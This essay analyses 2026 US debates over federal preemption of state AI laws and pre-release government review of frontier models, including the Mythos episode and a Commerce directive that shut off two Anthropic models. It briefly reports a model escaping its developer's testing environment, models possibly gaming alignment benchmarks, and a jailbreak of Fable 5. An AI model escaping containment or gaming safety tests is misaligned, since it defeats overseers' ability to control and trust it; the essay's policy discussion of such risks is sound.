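On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". A statute would avoid most of the problems with funding threats and agency action, so Rubenstein's objections to it are different. In *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, he mostly argues that the White House chose phrases with no settled meaning in preemption law, and that courts would interpret them in ways Congress may not expect.

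His examples include bias audits. A state could require developers to check their training data for racial and gender bias before they release a model to consumers.

"Undue burden" comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, where judges weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The White House wording concerns burdens on AI development and use, and Rubenstein finds no instruction to count the benefits. A developer could point to the cost of searching an enormous dataset and the delay to its release. The state would want to answer that audits prevent discrimination, but it might be limited to arguing that the cost was small. A judge could still read some balancing into "undue", because the word makes little sense without something to compare the burden with. It is uncertain whether the audit law would survive this test.

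The White House would let states keep "generally applicable" laws, such as those against fraud. The audit law enforces a general rule against discrimination, but its text applies only to AI. The framework does not specify whether the rule or the text matters, and Rubenstein expects companies to argue that the text does. There is little precedent against that argument. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, by the Institute for Law & AI, found no cases that do much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI. On the more natural reading, the audit law would probably lose this protection.

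A state requirement to audit training data would fare worst under the White House's proposal to keep states out of AI development. A judge who had to classify the audit would probably call it regulation of development, because developers choose and check training data before release. The state could reply that it regulates only the release, since a company that never offers its model to the public need not do an audit. Rubenstein considers the boundary between development and use unworkable, especially for AI agents that may keep adjusting themselves while people use them.

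The White House justified this last proposal by calling AI development "inherently interstate", with implications for foreign policy and national security. Rubenstein answers that these are reasons for Congress to regulate AI, but they don't show that states can't. Bullock makes a stronger version of the security argument. He writes that if AI becomes dangerous enough to need serious regulation, only the federal government will have the expertise and resources to regulate it, and it can't build them in a few months. But this is also mainly an argument for federal action, and Bullock himself opposes sweeping preemption.

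The framework would also stop states from punishing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. Rubenstein objects that states have long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. He also accuses AI companies of telling lawmakers that existing law is enough, then telling judges that it doesn't apply to them. In lawsuits over suicide and violence, chatbot developers have argued that their products are services, outside product liability law, and that they owe users no duty of care. The accusation is fair, but courts need not accept these arguments, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward.

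Rubenstein's simplest complaint is that states would give up much of their authority and, in exchange, developers would take on new duties only for child safety. The White House offered no federal rules on AI discrimination in hiring or lending and no safety evaluation of frontier models before release.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill to put CAISI into law, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in return for preemption. Their draft of the Great American AI Act, released on June 4, 2026, runs to 269 pages, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Frontier developers would have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and licensed outside auditors would examine how the developers manage catastrophic risks. CAISI would leave NIST, receive $100 million a year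 and oversee the auditors. For three years, the act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

The bill would regulate private companies directly, which largely removes the *Murphy* problem. The remaining dispute is about how much the states would lose. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept federal rules on catastrophic risk replacing the equivalent state rules, but he doubts courts would read the bill that narrowly, because its definition of "development" covers most of what happens before a model's release.

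Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out California's ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law stopped states from regulating. By the same reasoning, a state could not save the bias audit by making it a condition of selling the model. Bullock thinks the bill would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement law and a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt many states' rules on children's chatbots if developers could comply only by changing how they train their models.

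He worries even more about future laws, because the bill would block many of the ways states might respond to new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The three-year limit is some comfort, though three years is a long time in AI.

The compromise pleased few people. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Jung, House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, and Anthropic wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. Jung supports federal preemption but concluded that a patchwork of state laws "seems inevitable". In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and that Trump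 still opposed regulation.

### What states can still do

States can also permit things that federal law would otherwise forbid. In an August 2026 Just Security article, Schnabel and Crane describe how fear of antitrust law discourages AI developers from working together on security. Employees at some leading companies say their lawyers' concerns are a central reason they don't cooperate more. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments could let companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law.

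The Supreme Court has recognized this kind of state power since *Parker v. Brown* (1943). Private companies benefit only if the state clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what they do. Supervision could be hard because state officials would have to understand the companies' safety plans well enough to tell useful cooperation from a cartel, and Bullock doubts that states have the capacity even to run a demanding audit program. Authorizing a joint slowdown in training might also conflict with the Great American AI Act's ban on regulating development.

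AI companies soon asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together, and the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A willing state could offer some of the same protection without the administration's approval.

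Not all state officials want AI regulation left to the states. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). After the November midterms, Just Security's contributors emphasized different levels of government. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress to act decisively because of AI's importance to national security and foreign relations.

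## The return to federal model review in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers haven't discovered. It could reportedly do this in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose not to release the model widely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a few companies that run critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. Within weeks, there were reports that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos.

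No federal official could have made Anthropic hold Mythos back, and the White House's March framework had not proposed that power. After Mythos, officials in Washington began to seriously consider pre-deployment review, in which the government tests a model before its developer releases it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug".

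### The case for a power to pause releases

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights wanted the government to have a veto over model releases. In *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in Just Security on April 29, she argues that Anthropic's restraint was welcome but that nobody should have to depend on it. Another developer might release a similar model at once. It might also publish the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with a model in January 2025, and then nobody could withdraw the model. She finds existing laws too weak to prevent this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks but doesn't specify by how much, and the laws in California and New York require disclosure but don't let regulators stop a release.

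She proposes that a regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, test a model when its developer wants to release it broadly, and block the release if the risk is unacceptable. She compares this to a stress test for banks. For a threshold of harm, she points to California's SB 53, which sets it at 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage but only requires companies to report on their precautions. Governments could use the supply of advanced chips to enforce the rule, requiring a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power.

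The harm threshold would be difficult to apply. Testers can observe what a model does in a test, but to predict whether it would lead to 50 deaths, they would have to estimate who would misuse it, how well defenders would respond, and how much damage attackers could do without it.

A power over broad release would also come too late in some cases. It would not have stopped the unauthorized users who reached Mythos while Anthropic was keeping it from the public. In July, Representative Erin Houchin said that a leading American model had escaped its developer's testing environment (MINT Research, 2026). Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that governments could license the largest training runs, which would involve regulators earlier, but this is hard to reconcile with her assurance that regulators would stay out of training and testing.

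### The order of June 2

Trump planned to sign an order on model review in May but pulled it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. On June 2 he signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models.

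Law professor J. Benton Heath explains how the review would work in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026):

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building might need review.
2. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other agencies and tests the model's hacking abilities with classified benchmarks. If the model crosses a threshold, the NSA designates it a "covered frontier model".
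3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Companies can decline to take part. Trump also called for a voluntary clearinghouse on software flaws, and the White House later announced Gold Eagle.

Heath thinks many news reports were wrong to describe the 30 days as a review before public release, because the period ends when the trusted partners get the model. Trump did not define "trusted partner," limit how long the partners' early access could last, or say when everyone else would get the model. In principle, the government and a developer could restrict the model to these partners indefinitely.

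### Does a measurable risk justify a mandate?

Olaizola Rosenblat supports the benchmarks but objects to the disclaimer. In Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published three days after the order, she accepts that AI models are harder to test than drugs, which have fixed formulas, because a model's behavior depends on further training, its users and the systems it connects to. Tests for many kinds of harm are also contested. She thinks cybersecurity is different because the results are relatively objective, since a model either exploits a real flaw or doesn't. She therefore argues that the NSA's benchmarks would solve the technical problem, leaving only "a political choice" in the way of a binding rule. Without such a rule, the government has no way to deal with a developer that is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary or stops cooperating.

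She is right that hacking ability is easier to measure than most dangers. But someone still has to judge how many flaws a model must be able to find, and how difficult they must be, before it is too dangerous to release. Defenders need the same ability so they can find flaws first, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos to infrastructure companies. A regulator can't tell from a benchmark score whether a release would help attackers more than defenders.

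Secrecy would also matter more under a mandate. A company can volunteer for a classified test, but it would struggle to comply with a binding rule it couldn't read, or to challenge that rule in court. The government could publish the threshold while keeping the test questions secret.

Even an administration that wanted a compulsory permit system would probably have needed Congress to authorize it. Heath points out that Trump cited no statute in the order, and he expects that courts would quickly block such a system without one.

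The argument from measurement applies less well to other dangers. On June 10 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Olaizola Rosenblat herself considers tests for biological weapons far more contested than those for hacking. On loss of control, Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests. Some researchers and industry leaders now consider this danger urgent enough to justify slowing development, but a mandate that waited for a reliable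 threshold would not cover it.

A government can require tests without setting a pass mark. The reporting rules under Executive Order 14110 covered biological weapons and self-replication, although nobody had agreed on what counted as a dangerous score. A reliable threshold matters mainly if the government can block releases. Olaizola Rosenblat makes a reasonable case that Congress could create a power to block releases over cybersecurity risks. A duty to test and disclose looks more realistic at present for loss of control.

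A voluntary scheme has advantages. Officials can start without waiting for Congress, and they can change the tests as models change. *What Should Be Done*, published in former Trump adviser Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, warned in the summer of 2026 that a safety standard written immediately might be irrelevant by September. Delaying a release is also expensive, because developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Companies that trust the testers may also show them more, such as the model versions without safeguards that the CAISI agreements allow for.

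All this assumes that companies want to cooperate, and that cooperation doesn't leave them worse off.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Shortly after the order, Anthropic gave the government a preview of its latest model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. To comply, Anthropic turned off both models for all customers.

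The government believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that models already on the market posed the same risks, and that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

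The dispute complicates Olaizola Rosenblat's claim about measurement. Ten days after the order, the government and a developer disagreed about how serious a cyber risk was, including whether the safeguards worked and how much a failure mattered. A benchmark of the model's hacking ability would not have settled those questions.

Hendrix accuses the White House of improvising in its first real test over a frontier model. He objects that the government had no formal, binding process for handling model risks but was willing to shut down a model after release, and he expects allies to doubt whether they can rely on American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week earlier, the administration had issued a national security memorandum meant to ensure that no company could disable an AI system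 the American military relies on. Hendrix notes that the administration then made Anthropic disable a system allied governments relied on, when some of them were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

The charge is mostly fair. Ten days was too short to build the new review system, so some improvisation was inevitable, and a government may have to act quickly when it learns of a danger. But urgency doesn't explain why officials gave no public reasons, or why they cut off close allies along with adversaries. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed, with even less process. It was closer to a product recall, because customers already had the models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the government's reaction. Amodei's warnings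 may help explain the government's alarm, but they don't excuse the lack of process.

On June 15, Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, examined the directive in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government had not published the directive, so he had to infer its legal basis. He thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Egan found the breadth of this directive unprecedented, since it covered all foreign nationals everywhere and applied to models that had faced no export restrictions.

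He was largely right about the law. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, reported that Commerce had cited the act's provision on emerging technologies essential to national security, along with an export regulation on foreign military intelligence. It is less clear that the law suits AI models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited an earlier Just Security article by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that export rules were "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A model, by contrast, answers unlimited questions from users who may be anonymous. Cato also asked why, if the restrictions were legal and necessary, Commerce had not applied them to similar models from other companies.

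Egan raised the same question and noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. According to Quartz (2026), the Pentagon had formally designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March after a dispute over military use of its models, the first time it had used the label against an American company. Tess Bridgeman argued in Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* that the law lets the defense secretary exclude a company from contracts for sensitive military systems, but doesn't let him forbid contractors from doing other business with it.

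Egan writes that Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat publicly and telling Anthropic what it had to fix. He adds that unless the administration accepts broader safety rules, private one-off directives may be the only tool it has. This is a better argument for legislation than the one about benchmarks, because it should also appeal to people who worry more about arbitrary government than about AI. Commerce lifted the directive on June 30, eighteen days after issuing it.

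### Is review still voluntary?

Federal model review is legally voluntary, but companies have reason to doubt that it is voluntary in practice. Mayer Brown reported that by the end of June, another developer had said it was releasing new models first to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". No law required it to agree, but it had just seen Commerce shut off a competitor's models. In July, HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary the process was.

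*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called the month's events an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI. Later that summer, Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* described officials limiting access to models to groups of trusted partners and moving control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. Both changes fit the June order, which put the NSA in charge of the tests and had the government help choose who gets a model first.

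Congress has considered making some oversight compulsory. On July 23 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their Great American AI Act and would have the Commerce Department oversee frontier developers. Outside experts would judge whether developers' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, filed a competing bill the same day. MINT Research noted that the House then had two proposals for emergency powers over the same handful of companies. Neither bill has become law.

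### Disagreements over what should follow

Heath might not welcome a mandate. He sees the June order as an example of what he calls the "Chokepoint State", in which the executive governs by controlling access to something essential, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. Under the order, Treasury and other agencies would design the review framework with AI developers, and Heath notes that Trump named no other group. Leading companies could use the government's approval to protect their position, while smaller ones struggle to become trusted partners. He argues that making the process mandatory would only entrench this.

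The limited release in June fits Heath's account well. The directive against Anthropic fits less well, because he expected leading companies to gain from the arrangement. He did write, however, that the government could use such control against its enemies. His objection applies more to this particular process than to mandates in general. If Congress published the threshold and set rules for who gets early access, officials would have less room for favoritism.

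By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had called for another form of oversight, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Suzanne Nossel (2026) judges the idea from her experience on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. She argues that evaluators need independence, information, money, and enough clout to enforce their decisions.

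Julie Owono, writing in Just Security in March, points out that even her own board relies on a trust funded only by Meta. She considers this a weakness, though she thinks it has not compromised the board's independence. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations draws a comparison with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

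Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and other experts, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and publish their methods and findings. It would also bar developers from owning evaluators or paying them according to what they find. One reason for doubt is that an evaluator could meet all these conditions and still have no power to stop a release. Cotra has a more basic worry, that companies don't yet make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to check.

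Ben Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, disputes the main political argument against slowing down, which is that a slower pace in the United States would let China win the AI race. He contends that people who believe this misread Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. If Vagle is right, the United States could probably adopt the 90-day review that Trump shortened, or even a binding one, without letting China win.

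A Chinese developer can matter without being ahead, though. In July, commercial frontier models' safety filters blocked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from investigating a security incident, so its staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Attackers can also download such models, which an American review before release would not cover. The federal government may also struggle to regulate these models directly. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, another Just Security article, argues that recent rulings have left the government only a narrow path to doing so.
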